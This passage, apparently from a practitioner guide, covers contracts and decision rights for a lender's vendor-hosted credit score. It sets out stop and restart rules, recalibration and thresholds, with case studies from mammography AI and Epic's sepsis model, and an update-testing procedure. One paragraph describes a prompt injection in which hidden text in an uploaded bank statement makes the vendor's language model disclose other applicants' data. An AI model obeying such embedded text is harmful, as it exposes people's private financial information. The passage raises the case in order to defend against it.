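Suppose an hour without the score costs the lender $1,000 in overtime and delayed applications, while an hour of faulty scoring costs $20,000 in bad loans, wrongful refusals and the work of correcting them. Stopping for an hour is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5 percent. A duty manager who sees an odd run of refusals at 11 p.m. can easily put the chance of a fault that high.

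On the same figures, restarting makes sense only once the chance that the fault remains is below 5 percent. Getting there requires finding the cause, repairing the fault, testing the repair, and having someone competent to judge all three. There is usually time to find that person while the fallback is running.

The case for stopping the model early is weaker when the fallback is poor. If the lender has two loan officers and a queue of hundreds, an hour's stop might cost $10,000, and the duty manager should be at least 50 percent sure before stopping the model. Acting on less certainty also causes more false alarms. When duty managers stop the model at 5 percent certainty, 19 in 20 stops turn out to be needless. The lender has to review these stops without punishing whoever made them, or the next duty manager will wait for certainty.

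### Approval, refusal, deferral or notice

If a change needs the lender's prior approval, the old version stays in place until the lender agrees. If the lender has only a right to refuse, the change goes ahead on the announced date unless the lender objects, in which case the old version stays for the rest of the contract. A right to defer only postpones the change, say by three months. A lender entitled only to notice can use the time to test, prepare its fallback or leave.

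A vendor that serves 100 lenders from one system can give them a right stronger than notice only if it runs several versions at once. Otherwise, one lender's objection would block a change for the other 99. If the vendor releases a version every month and lenders may defer for three months, it runs at most four versions at once. If lenders may refuse outright, it could be running 25 after two years, and each would need servers, security fixes and engineers who remember how it works. Requiring prior approval is likely to be even more expensive, because lenders that never answer the email also stay on old versions. Notice requires only a message and a release calendar, but it delays improvements that the vendor could have shipped immediately.

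A small lender can realistically get notice of a model change, and can often defer the change by choosing a vendor that already sells pinned versions and so already pays to run old ones. tianpan.co's *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* (2026) suggests that buyers with enterprise agreements can get 12 months' notice before a version retires, and treats six months as the minimum. This is one practitioner's blog and weak evidence of what small firms get, but its advice to put the notice period in the contract is sound, because the vendor can edit a documentation page at any time.

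Even the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, requires the buyer's approval for only some changes. The seller must ask before it changes the underlying AI model in a way that breaks agreed requirements, such as the model's country of origin or where it processes data. The buyer may approve, attach conditions or refuse, and may end the contract if it refuses. For other modifications, including tuning and retraining, the buyer gets 90 days' notice and a repeat of the original acceptance tests.

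The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give the buyer no right to approve, defer or refuse an update. After a "substantial modification", the supplier must repeat its own assessment and update the documentation, and the buyer may carry out an audit. The clauses are a working document for public bodies, but private companies may also use them, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

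Firms that accept standard terms start from a much weaker position. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the online terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. In 83 of them, one party could change the terms without the other's consent, and 76 expressly gave that power to the provider alone. In 47, the provider owed no meaningful notice, and some providers promised only to update the "last revised" date. These figures cover changes to the contract, not to the model. The study also left out cloud platforms and several enterprise products that rely on private contracts, so it describes what a firm gets if it does not negotiate.

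Other evidence suggests that AI vendors concede less than ordinary software vendors. In a Stanford analysis reported in PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses*, 17 percent of AI contracts included a clear commitment to follow all applicable laws, compared with 36 percent of standard software subscriptions. The analysis used data from TermScout, a contract certification company, according to Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*.

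### When the lender and the vendor disagree

Suppose that on a Friday night the vendor discovers that hidden text in an uploaded bank statement can make its language model reveal other applicants' data. The vendor has a fix, but the lender has not tested it. If the lender could veto the fix, it might leave all the vendor's other customers exposed while its staff spent the weekend testing. The table therefore gives the lender no veto, but the lender still decides whether to keep using the score. The duty manager can stop using the score altogether, or hold back only the applicants who score between 6 and 10 percent until someone has rerun a file of old applications through the repaired system.

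The contract should keep this exception narrow, or the vendor will start to label ordinary releases as emergencies. Bouzoukas's checklist for boards, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, includes an agreed definition of an emergency change and gives outages, security issues and severe defects as examples. An emergency release should contain only the repair, and the risk head should review it within, say, five working days. If the risk head rejects it, the vendor should have to produce a second fix that closes the hole without changing the scores, because simply removing the first would reopen the hole.

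Published clauses don't suit urgent changes well. The standard cloud clauses in the European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) let a provider amend the agreement by itself for security reasons, but only on 30 days' notice unless the law requires otherwise. In the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the 90 days' notice also applies to error corrections, while an optional clause requires the seller to patch vulnerabilities in open-source code as soon as possible. A lender that borrows from either document should add a way to make changes overnight in real emergencies.

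A different dispute arises if the vendor's duty engineer stops version 4 because it has begun to misclassify some wages as gambling winnings. By Monday the lender has 600 applications waiting and wants the model restarted, arguing that the fault affects few of its borrowers. The vendor refuses. The lender may be right about its borrowers, but only the vendor can inspect the model. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the vendor may also have a legal duty to keep a non-compliant system switched off. The vendor should therefore be able to veto a restart for safety reasons, but not over an unpaid invoice.

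If the vendor had an unlimited veto over restarting the model, it could keep the score off for months. The lender can ask for written reasons and supporting evidence within four hours, use of the last approved version in the meantime if that version doesn't have the fault, and no fees while the score is off. Named executives from both companies should speak within a day. If they still disagree after five working days, an independent tester whom both companies chose at signing can run the lender's own applications through the model. If the tester finds the model safe for those applications, the vendor either restarts it or pays the lender's costs of leaving. The lender will have to draft these terms itself, because neither the Australian template nor the European Commission's procurement clauses provide for a restart. The template requires the seller to stop the system immediately after an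 incident, and the Commission's clauses require immediate corrective action.

The vendor may instead object when the lender wants to stop the model. It stands to lose fees and perhaps the repayment data it trains on, and it may honestly believe that the lender has misread a chart. The lender should be able to stop the model anyway. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an AI agent immediately, "even if the vendor disagrees". These rights apply when the agent behaves unpredictably or creates compliance risks, so a vendor could argue afterwards that the agent had done neither. An unconditional right avoids that argument and leaves only payment to settle. The contract might keep a minimum fee running while the score is off and refund it if the vendor was at fault, so that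 the duty manager can stop the model without worrying about fees.

The vendor should still have a chance to warn the lender, since it may know that the lender's dashboard has failed and the model has not, but it should not be able to delay the stop while the two companies talk. The stop must also affect only the lender's own decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency's template requires a circuit-breaker that the buyer can trigger both by instructing the seller and through a tool the buyer can access. If the vendor objects, only the tool is of much use. The template also forbids the seller to insert code that would shut down or disable the product, so anyone who copies both clauses should exempt the circuit-breaker.

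### Putting the table into the contract

The table binds only the lender's staff until the contract repeats it, and the contract must first define "change". The European Commission's procurement clauses define a "Substantial Modification" much as the AI Act does. A version that returns scores a tenth higher might not qualify, especially since foreseen changes are excluded and the supplier writes the assessment that determines which changes were foreseen. The Australian list, which covers technical enhancements, tuning, retraining, corrections and upgrades, is broader. The lender can also count as a change anything that moves a score in an agreed file of applications by more than 0.2 percentage points, whatever the vendor calls it.

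The contract should also name the model version. The European Commission's cloud clauses require both parties' consent to most amendments of the agreement, but replacing version 3 with version 4 is arguably not an amendment if the agreement never mentioned version 3. tianpan.co warns that an order form for "the latest model" has the same weakness. The clauses also let a provider make a beneficial change without the customer's consent on 30 days' notice, and if the provider follows the procedure, the customer is treated as having accepted the change. The notice must explain the consequences for typical customers but not for each one, so the lender would still have to find out how the change affects its own applicants.

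Taylor Wessing's *The EU Data Act SCCs*, a law firm's commentary, says that most cloud agreements give providers broad rights to change the service, and that the standard contractual clauses (SCCs) could add substantial administrative work for providers. The SCCs are voluntary, so a vendor may well refuse them. According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, the Recommendation is now available with translations, and a lender should copy from that text rather than the 2025 draft.

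For each post in the table, the contract should list a deputy and a staffed telephone number. The cloud clauses already require the provider to keep its main, technical and administrative contacts in one place with the contract documents. The lender should add its own contacts and a rule for what happens when someone can't be reached. For example, if neither the release manager nor the deputy answers within 15 minutes, the duty engineer may revert the model at the lender's request. If the lender's approver doesn't answer, the change is postponed.

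The lender has no contract with the developer of the language model that reads the bank statements, so it must get any promises about that model from the vendor. If the lender needs 30 days to test a new language model and the vendor needs 20 days to test it first, the developer must give 50 days' notice. If the developer gives only 14, the vendor has to keep the old language model running for another 36 days or break its promise to the lender. A small vendor can't force better terms on a large developer, but it can disclose the real notice period before the lender signs, or keep a second language model tested and ready.

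Some vendors may not know the answer. Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), a lawyer's account of two roundtables with in-house counsel that July, says buyers need to ask about third-party models, among other things, and reports that vendors too often can't answer basic questions about their own products. The Commission's procurement clauses require the supplier to document its licences and other arrangements for third-party tools. The buyer can then see a gap in the notice periods, but the supplier doesn't have to close it. The Australian template goes further by requiring the seller to identify its suppliers on request and remain responsible for their part of the work. After a risk review, the buyer can also demand that the seller stop using a particular supplier.

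A vendor is unlikely to take these rules seriously unless the contract includes remedies for breaking them. If a provider breaks the amendment rules in the European Commission's cloud clauses, the customer may end the contract at no extra cost and recover its losses, including the cost of switching. It may also ask a court to order the provider to continue the agreed service. The Australian template gives the seller five days to propose a cure when the buyer asks for one. A lender would probably benefit more if the vendor had to restore the approved version and, at its own expense, rescore everyone the unapproved version scored. The lender could then find the people it had wrongly refused. Damages may not cover that work, because vendors usually limit them. Of the 86 sets of terms that Newman and Sawicki studied, 72 fixed or capped damages, and 24 of those set the limit at what the customer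 had paid.

### Where these rights fail

A lender's model risk committee can't hold every approval in the table, because a committee that meets monthly can't stop a faulty version on a Saturday night. It can approve new versions, set the rules for stopping in advance, such as how many refusals in an hour justify a stop, and review each stop afterwards. The lender can test the night-time arrangement by phoning its own duty manager and the vendor's duty engineer at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

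Other rights fail because nobody can carry them out. The lender may have a contractual right to return to version 3 when the vendor has already deleted it, or the only login for the stop tool may belong to someone who has left the company. Before the lender signs the contract, and perhaps twice a year afterwards, each person in the "carries out" column should perform the action in a test system. If someone can't, the lender has to provide the means or change that entry in the table.

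Online terms can override a contract that the lender has negotiated. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that vendors' AI addenda appear in terms of use and licences, sometimes long after the parties have signed. An analyst at the lender might accept one by clicking "I agree" to open a dashboard. In Newman and Sawicki's sample, 58 of the 86 sets of terms had a merger clause, which cancels promises made outside the written agreement. American courts generally enforce such clauses, so a sales manager's email promising 90 days' notice could be unenforceable.

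The lender needs a clause that ranks the negotiated contract above every online document, including any the vendor writes later. The Digital Transformation Agency's template makes click-through terms unenforceable, and the European Commission's cloud clauses override conflicting terms on the same subject. The Commission's procurement clauses, which form a schedule to a larger agreement, contain no such ranking, so a lender that attaches them has to write one into the main agreement. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells says in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary gives little help in fitting these clauses into the rest of the contract.

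## Recalibrating the model and setting its threshold

A lender can recalibrate a vendor's score without changing the model, by correcting each score after receiving it. The correction may be a formula with only one or two parameters, which the lender estimates by comparing past borrowers' scores with their repayment records.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the actual number of defaults divided by the expected number. The lender calculates the expected number by adding up the predicted probabilities of default for all the loans it made in a period. If it made 10,000 loans with an average predicted probability of 4 percent, it expected 400 defaults. If 600 borrowers defaulted, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the predicted probabilities were too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they were too high.

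Chance also moves the ratio. With a perfectly calibrated score, 10,000 such loans would produce between about 360 and 440 defaults 19 times out of 20, so the ratio would usually fall between 0.9 and 1.1. With 1,000 loans, it could easily be from 0.7 to 1.3. Both ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, so the ratio is likely to vary more.

The calibration intercept expresses the same average error in a form that an analyst can use directly to correct the scores. It is the constant that, when added to the logit of every score, makes the scores best fit the actual outcomes. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. An intercept of zero means the scores are right on average, and a positive intercept means they are too low.

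Scores can be right on average but wrong for the riskiest and safest applicants. To check for this, the analyst also fits a number that multiplies every logit, called the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the scores have the right spread. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, so the riskiest applicants score too high and the safest too low. If the slope is above 1, the scores are too close to the average.

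A calibration plot can reveal errors that don't show up in either number. The analyst sorts the loans by score, divides them into perhaps ten groups of equal size, and plots each group's default rate against its average score. If the score is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures and calls the plot, drawn with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. Both that paper and the guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advise against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which returns only a p-value and so doesn't show the size or direction of the error. A model with a trivial error will fail the test on a very large portfolio, and one with a serious error may pass on a small one.

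Ranking is measured separately, usually by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dividing every score by 100 would not change the AUC, but a lender that kept the same threshold would then approve almost everybody. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23 percent more cancers than it predicted. A lender therefore cannot judge a model's calibration from its AUC alone.

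### Four ways to correct the scores

An intercept shift adds the same constant to the logit of every score. Logistic recalibration multiplies each logit by a slope and then adds a constant. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and applicants who score 6 percent default 6 percent of the time. A score of 2 percent then becomes 2.5 percent, and a score of 20 percent becomes 16 percent. Both methods leave the applicants in the same order.

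Isotonic regression assumes only that the default rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose three equally large groups of borrowers scored 5, 6 and 7 percent, and their default rates were 6, 9 and 7 percent. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both the average, 8 percent. The corrected scores form a staircase that can fit errors of almost any shape, such as scores that are accurate up to 5 percent and far too low above it. But everyone on one step gets the same corrected score, so a threshold can't separate them. When there are few defaults, the position of the steps also depends largely on chance.

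Refitting re-estimates the weight of every input. It is the only one of the four methods that can improve the ranking, but it requires the model's design and the applicants' incomes, debts and other inputs. With a hosted score, normally only the vendor has both.

| Method | What it estimates | Data needed | Can the lender do it with a hosted score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | One constant | Scores and outcomes, with roughly 100 to 200 defaults | Yes |
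| Logistic recalibration | A constant and a slope | The same, with more defaults and a good spread of scores | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase with many steps | The same, with many defaults near the threshold | Yes |
| Refitting | The weight of every input | Inputs and outcomes, with far more defaults | Rarely |

The more numbers a method estimates, the more easily it overfits, meaning it fits chance patterns in the sample and does worse on new cases. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how quickly this happens. They built a score from American school pupils' 2015 survey answers to identify those who had attempted suicide in the past year, then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The score continued to rank pupils well (AUC between 0.852 and 0.860), but it overstated the average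 risk in three of the four surveys.

Ma and colleagues then corrected the score with samples of 250 to 4,000 new answers, repeating each exercise 50 times. With 250 answers, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and the intercept shift always did better. With 1,000 answers, the shift brought calibration within their preset limits in 76 to 88 percent of repetitions, depending on the survey, and with 2,000 answers, in at least 92 percent.

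For recalibration, the number of defaults matters more than the number of loans. In the school survey, about one pupil in ten reported an attempt, so a sample of 1,000 held about 100 attempts. A lender with a 6 percent default rate needs nearly 1,700 loans to collect 100 defaults, and one with a 1 percent rate needs 10,000. This conversion is rough because loan data differ from school survey data, but it shows why small lenders struggle to do more than shift the intercept.

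*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* supports the same conclusion. Refitting never beat recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it. Using a series of statistical tests to choose among no change, recalibration and refitting didn't help either. But a shift can't fix a score that has begun to rank borrowers incorrectly. If the AUC has fallen a lot, the lender has to ask the vendor for a new model.

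### How a correction changes who gets a loan

Suppose the lender also sells a small, expensive loan with a default-risk threshold of 12 percent instead of 8. The lender earns $300 from a borrower who repays and loses $2,200 on one who defaults. At a 12 percent risk of default, the expected gain (88 percent of $300) equals the expected loss (12 percent of $2,200), so the lender refuses anyone riskier.

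The average predicted default rate on these loans turns out to be 4 percent, and the observed rate is 6 percent. The lender can approximate the intercept shift by subtracting one logit from the other:

logit(0.06) − logit(0.04) = −2.75 + 3.18 ≈ 0.43

Adding 0.43 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 1.53. An applicant who scored 10 percent has odds of 0.111. The correction raises them to 0.170, which is a probability of about 14.5 percent. The lender would have accepted this applicant yesterday and refuses the same person today, although the threshold has stayed at 12 percent and the vendor has not touched the model. (A proper fit would give a slightly larger shift, because the scores vary around their average.)

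A corrected score of 12 percent corresponds to an old score of about 8.2 percent, so whoever recalibrates the model and leaves the threshold at 12 percent changes who is refused. The lender now refuses applicants whose old scores were between 8.2 and 12 percent, just as if it had kept the old scores and lowered its threshold to 8.2 percent.

The lender has good reason to make this correction. It expected to earn $50 on an applicant who scored 10 percent, but at the true risk of 14.5 percent it loses about $64. It could keep accepting the same people by raising the threshold on the corrected scores to about 17.3 percent, but then it would knowingly make loans at a loss.

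The threshold has to reflect how much harm each of the two kinds of error does, which depends on the firm's business or the hospital's patients. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10 percent threshold for extensive ovarian surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians in different countries gave researchers thresholds ranging from 5 to 40 percent. Analysing the scores cannot settle such a disagreement, so a vendor's statistical skill does not give it a special claim to choose the threshold.

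The lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Once it starts refusing those with old scores between 8.2 and 12 percent, it stops learning whether they would have repaid, so it may never find out if the correction was too large. It could keep collecting repayment data by accepting, say, one in fifty of those applicants at random and bearing any losses.

An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. Suppose half the borrowers came through a website and defaulted at 8 percent, while the other half came through branches and defaulted at 4 percent. The same shift would leave the online scores too low and make the branch scores, which were already accurate, too high. The lender needs a separate plot for each large group of customers before it corrects everyone by the same amount.

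### When a hospital uses a threshold set elsewhere

Breast screening in Scotland clearly shows how much a threshold matters. In 2023 researchers in Aberdeen published a test of Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on three years of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from the regional screening service. Mia gives each examination a number from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if that number reaches a threshold. It ranked the examinations very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recommended recalling 48.3 percent of the women in the test set, while the first radiologist to read the images recalled 5.4 percent.

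Kheiron calculated a new threshold from a separate sample of the service's examinations. The researchers then saw the recall rate jump on different dates on different X-ray machines, although Mia had not changed. Each jump coincided with a software upgrade on the machine. The monthly recall rate was between 8 and 13 percent before the upgrades and between 24 and 39 percent after them. The radiologists' accuracy did not fall. Kheiron supplied one threshold for the old software and a higher one for the new, and with both in place the recall rate across the test set was 13.0 percent.

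At the new thresholds, which lowered the recall rate, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, down from 298 at the preset threshold. The change would have avoided about 16,000 recalls but left 21 more cancers unflagged, or about one for every 760 recalls avoided. Kheiron had the skill to calculate the thresholds, but the screening service should decide whether avoiding those recalls justifies flagging fewer cancers.

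The same difficulty arose in a live deployment in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) connected Google's mammography system to two National Health Service (NHS) screening services in late 2023. Its results did not affect anyone's care. They had set the thresholds using examinations mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3 percent of women for recall at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers. It still ranked examinations as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98.

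Nobody yet knew which of these women had cancer, so Kelly and colleagues used the model's recall rate as a substitute. They aimed to keep it within 2 percentage points of the first reader's rate and limited how many cases would go to arbitration, where a panel reviews the images. With new thresholds, the model's recall rate fell to 6.7 percent at the first service and 10 percent at the second, while the first readers recalled 4.7 percent at both. That brought the first service just within the 2-point limit but left the second well outside it.

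A rule based on recall rates gives an answer in two weeks instead of years, but it can flag a real change as a fault. Cancer was more common among the women screened in the second period, which would raise the recall rate of a perfect system too. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016. If a hospital matched its system's recall rate too closely to theirs, the system might no longer detect some of the cancers that the readers miss. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate changes, but think that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

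One threshold may not even suit a single screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine in Switzerland. On the program's scale of 0 to 100, the best single threshold was 23, but the best separate thresholds were 16 for the Philips machine, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. Using the separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent and caught two more cancers.

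On the Philips machine, however, a better threshold raised the share of cancers flagged only from 66 to 77 percent, while radiologists working without the AI had found 94 percent. Blum and colleagues suggest that a screening programme may have to stop using AI on certain machines. Their exact thresholds are less reliable than the differences between machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, only 35 of the Philips examinations involved cancer, and their method gave equal weight to sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged). Van Calster and colleagues object to that method because a missed cancer is almost always worse than an unnecessary recall.

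The sample used to set a threshold therefore has to resemble the people and equipment the model will be used with. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested the effect of mismatched samples on three AI systems in Sweden. When they set thresholds on Philips images and applied them to GE images, the systems found 13 to 33 percent fewer cancers. When they set thresholds on GE images and applied them to Philips images, the false-alarm rate rose by 63 to 442 percent. Thresholds set only on women in their forties at least doubled the false-alarm rate among women of all ages. A lender could make the same mistake by setting a threshold on last year's branch customers and using it for people who apply through a price-comparison website.

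### Local training for the Epic Sepsis Model

Some vendors offer to fit the model to each customer. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, also has a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. With version 2, released in 2022, a hospital can have the model trained further on data from its own past patients and choose the score that triggers an alert. Epic says that by August 2025, version 2 was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

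Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each trained version 2 of the model locally. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and did better than version 1 at every site. The threshold score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few, even if both had trained the model locally.

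At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. Much of this is due to the rarity of sepsis rather than poor calibration. At Emory, about 35 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, so catching 60 percent of those cases means 21 correct alerts. The model also flagged about 6 percent of the other 965 patients, which adds 58 false alerts. Emory could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but it would then miss more cases. Recalibration alone can't improve this trade-off, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk.

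All four systems used locally trained models, so it is uncertain how much the local training helped. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score and found an AUC of 0.86, well within the range of the locally trained models. The patients and the definition of sepsis differed, so this is only weak evidence that local training adds little.

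Tuttle and colleagues also showed how much a performance figure depends on what the analyst counts. When they judged the predictions hour by hour instead of by hospital stay, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. A contract that promises "an AUC of at least 0.85" therefore guarantees little unless it specifies how the AUC is calculated.

Under Epic's arrangement, the training data include the hospital's own patients, and the hospital decides how many alerts its staff must handle. The hospital still has to agree with the vendor on who decides when to retrain the model, who tests the result, and whether the next release will keep the local fit. It also has to review its threshold after each retraining, because a threshold of 29 may produce twice as many alerts with the new version as with the old one.

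### Who should do the work

The best argument for leaving recalibration to the vendor is that the vendor has more data. A lender that makes 500 loans a year with a 6 percent default rate sees about 30 defaults, so its observed-to-expected ratio could easily be between 0.65 and 1.35 by chance. A vendor that serves 100 such lenders sees 3,000 defaults a year and can detect a much smaller error, if the lenders send it their repayment records.

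The vendor is also likely to have more skill. The Aberdeen researchers considered letting screening centres adjust the threshold themselves, but thought many would lack the data or expertise to do it well. Hospitals also have a legal reason to leave adjustment to the manufacturer, because a hospital that adjusts a device's scores may take on a manufacturer's duties.

A score can be well calibrated across 100 lenders and still be 50 percent too low at one of them. Pooling data makes the vendor's estimate of the average risk more precise, but an individual lender's risk can differ from that average. The mammography studies found the same problem with imaging machines, where a threshold that suited the whole Swiss programme failed on the Philips images.

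Firms also have reason to check their vendors' figures. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 22 studies of Epic's models by outside researchers. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. A model that identifies patients who may need end-of-life care averaged 0.76, against Epic's 0.89. But Epic's figure for its index of patient deterioration, 0.80, was almost the same as the outside researchers' 0.79. Models often do worse away from the hospitals where their developers tested them, so the gaps don't prove that Epic chose flattering results. Whatever the cause, the lower figure is the useful one for a hospital deciding whether to rely on the sepsis model.

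A vendor that earns a fee for each loan may also gain from scores that are slightly too low, because they bring in more fees while the lender bears the defaults. A sales manager at the lender with a monthly target would like low scores too. The person who measures calibration should not gain from loan fees or sales targets, so the risk head should do it.

The lender should therefore measure calibration even if the vendor corrects the model. It already holds the repayment records. It needs to store every score it receives, with the date and model version, and match each score to the loan's outcome. An analyst can then calculate the ratio and slope and draw the plot without access to the vendor's model. If the lender has too few defaults to estimate a correction, the vendor can estimate one from pooled data, and the lender can test it on loans that the vendor did not use. The credit head chooses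 the threshold. In a hospital, clinicians choose it within the settings that the manufacturer allows.

The lender and the vendor must not both correct the same error. Suppose the lender adds 0.43 to every logit on its own server, and a month later the vendor builds the same correction into the score. An applicant who originally scored 10 percent now gets 14.5 percent from the vendor and 20.7 percent after the lender's correction. The lender can prevent this by tying its correction to one version of the score, so that it switches off when a new version arrives. The contract should also require the vendor to announce every recalibration, including those it considers routine maintenance.

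An annual date is not enough as the only trigger for a review. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that their calibration error rose and fell from day to day as the training data aged, rather than growing steadily as expected. Loans behave differently from clicks, and the test covered days, not years, but the result is a reason to watch outcomes as well as the date.

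This lender's score predicts default within two years, so the newest loans with complete outcomes are already two years old and may have been scored by a different version. Two other measures are available sooner. The lender knows each day's refusal rate that same day, and after six months it knows what share of borrowers have missed two payments, which it can compare with the share among older loans that had similar scores. A sudden change in either measure is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show by itself that the scores are wrong.

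*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a chart suited to outcomes that arrive gradually. As outcomes come in, the chart adds their evidence of miscalibration to a running total and signals when the total crosses a limit. A small but persistent error can therefore trigger a review even if no single month looks alarming.

A review can end without a change to the model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested several maintenance policies on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. One family of rules left the model alone while applicants' characteristics were stable, recalibrated it when they had shifted moderately and the calibration error was high, and retrained it only after a severe shift. Compared with retraining every year, the best of these rules gave steadier results and cut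 the cost by about 73 percent, with a modest loss of ranking ability. The size of that saving depends on the assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. Rahman and Tabassum also picked the best rule after seeing how all the candidates had performed over the whole period, so a lender that has to choose its rule in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

Sensible triggers for this lender would be a new version of the score, a new source of applicants or data, a change of more than a fifth in the weekly refusal rate, and an observed-to-expected ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 on at least 100 defaults. A hospital would add any scanner software upgrade. The lender should write these limits down before it sees the figures, because otherwise a sales manager and a risk head will probably disagree about whether a ratio of 1.25 is high.

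## Testing and approving a vendor's change

Before a lender moves from version 3 of its credit score to version 4, it has to find out which applicants the new version would treat differently and decide whether it can accept those differences. The vendor's tests can't settle this because they usually pool data from all its customers.

### Eight steps from notice to full use

The procedure below suits a change that could affect who gets a loan. It uses the posts listed in the lender's decision-rights table. The lender sets the limits for each step before it sees any results.

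| Step | Passes if | Fails if | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Vendor names the version, the date, every component that changes and its own test results | Anything is missing; the notice period then doesn't start | Model owner |
| Classification | Lender can tell which decisions the change could affect | Nobody can tell; the lender then treats the change as major | Risk head |
| Access | Lender can call the new version by its usual route while the old one still runs | Vendor offers only a demonstration, or nothing | Model owner |
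| Replay on stored cases | Calibration and newly wrong decisions stay within the limits | Either exceeds its limit | Risk head |
| Shadow run | Refusals, errors and response times match what the replay predicted | Live results differ and nobody can explain why | Risk head |
| Limited release | Staff and systems handle the new version's decisions correctly | Complaints or corrections by loan officers exceed the limit | Risk head to start, duty manager to finish |
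| Approval | Every earlier step has passed | A step is unfinished, or the credit head objects | Risk head |
| Watch period | Refusals and early missed payments stay within the limits | Either exceeds its limit; the lender goes back to the old version | Model owner, then risk head |

The notice has to be specific because the lender uses it to decide what to test. If the vendor writes only that version 4 is "more accurate", the lender won't know that the language model behind the bank-statement reader has changed as well.

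The risk head classifies the change by its possible effect on decisions. This classification is a guess, so the lender should replay a few hundred stored applications even when a change looks minor. If no score moves by more than the contract's limit of 0.2 percentage points, the model owner can approve the change and skip the remaining steps.

For the access step, the lender needs the new version with the prompts, filters and connections it will use in production. In a practitioner's blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) warns that a demonstration on a separate endpoint would not show how the deployed service behaves. Zava recommends trying out the test route during the pilot, before the buyer depends on it.

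In the replay, the lender sends the same old applications to both versions on the same day. It should rerun version 3 instead of using its stored scores, because the credit bureau's data or the vendor's other components may have changed since those were recorded. If the system includes a language model, two runs of version 3 may give different decisions on the same application. If they differ on 5 of 3,000 applications, for example, five differences between version 3 and version 4 would not be evidence of a change.

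The replay file should contain loans that are at least two years old, so that the lender knows who defaulted. If the lender sends repayment records to the vendor for training, it has to leave out the records for these loans. Otherwise version 4 may do well on them only because it has already learned from them.

Unlike stored cases, a shadow run tests version 4 with this month's applicants and the live connections between systems. At 200 applications a day, thirty days give 6,000 comparisons. The lender checks them for missing answers, slow responses and applicants whose scores have changed a lot. The comparisons can't show whether version 4 predicts defaults better, because nobody will know that for two years.

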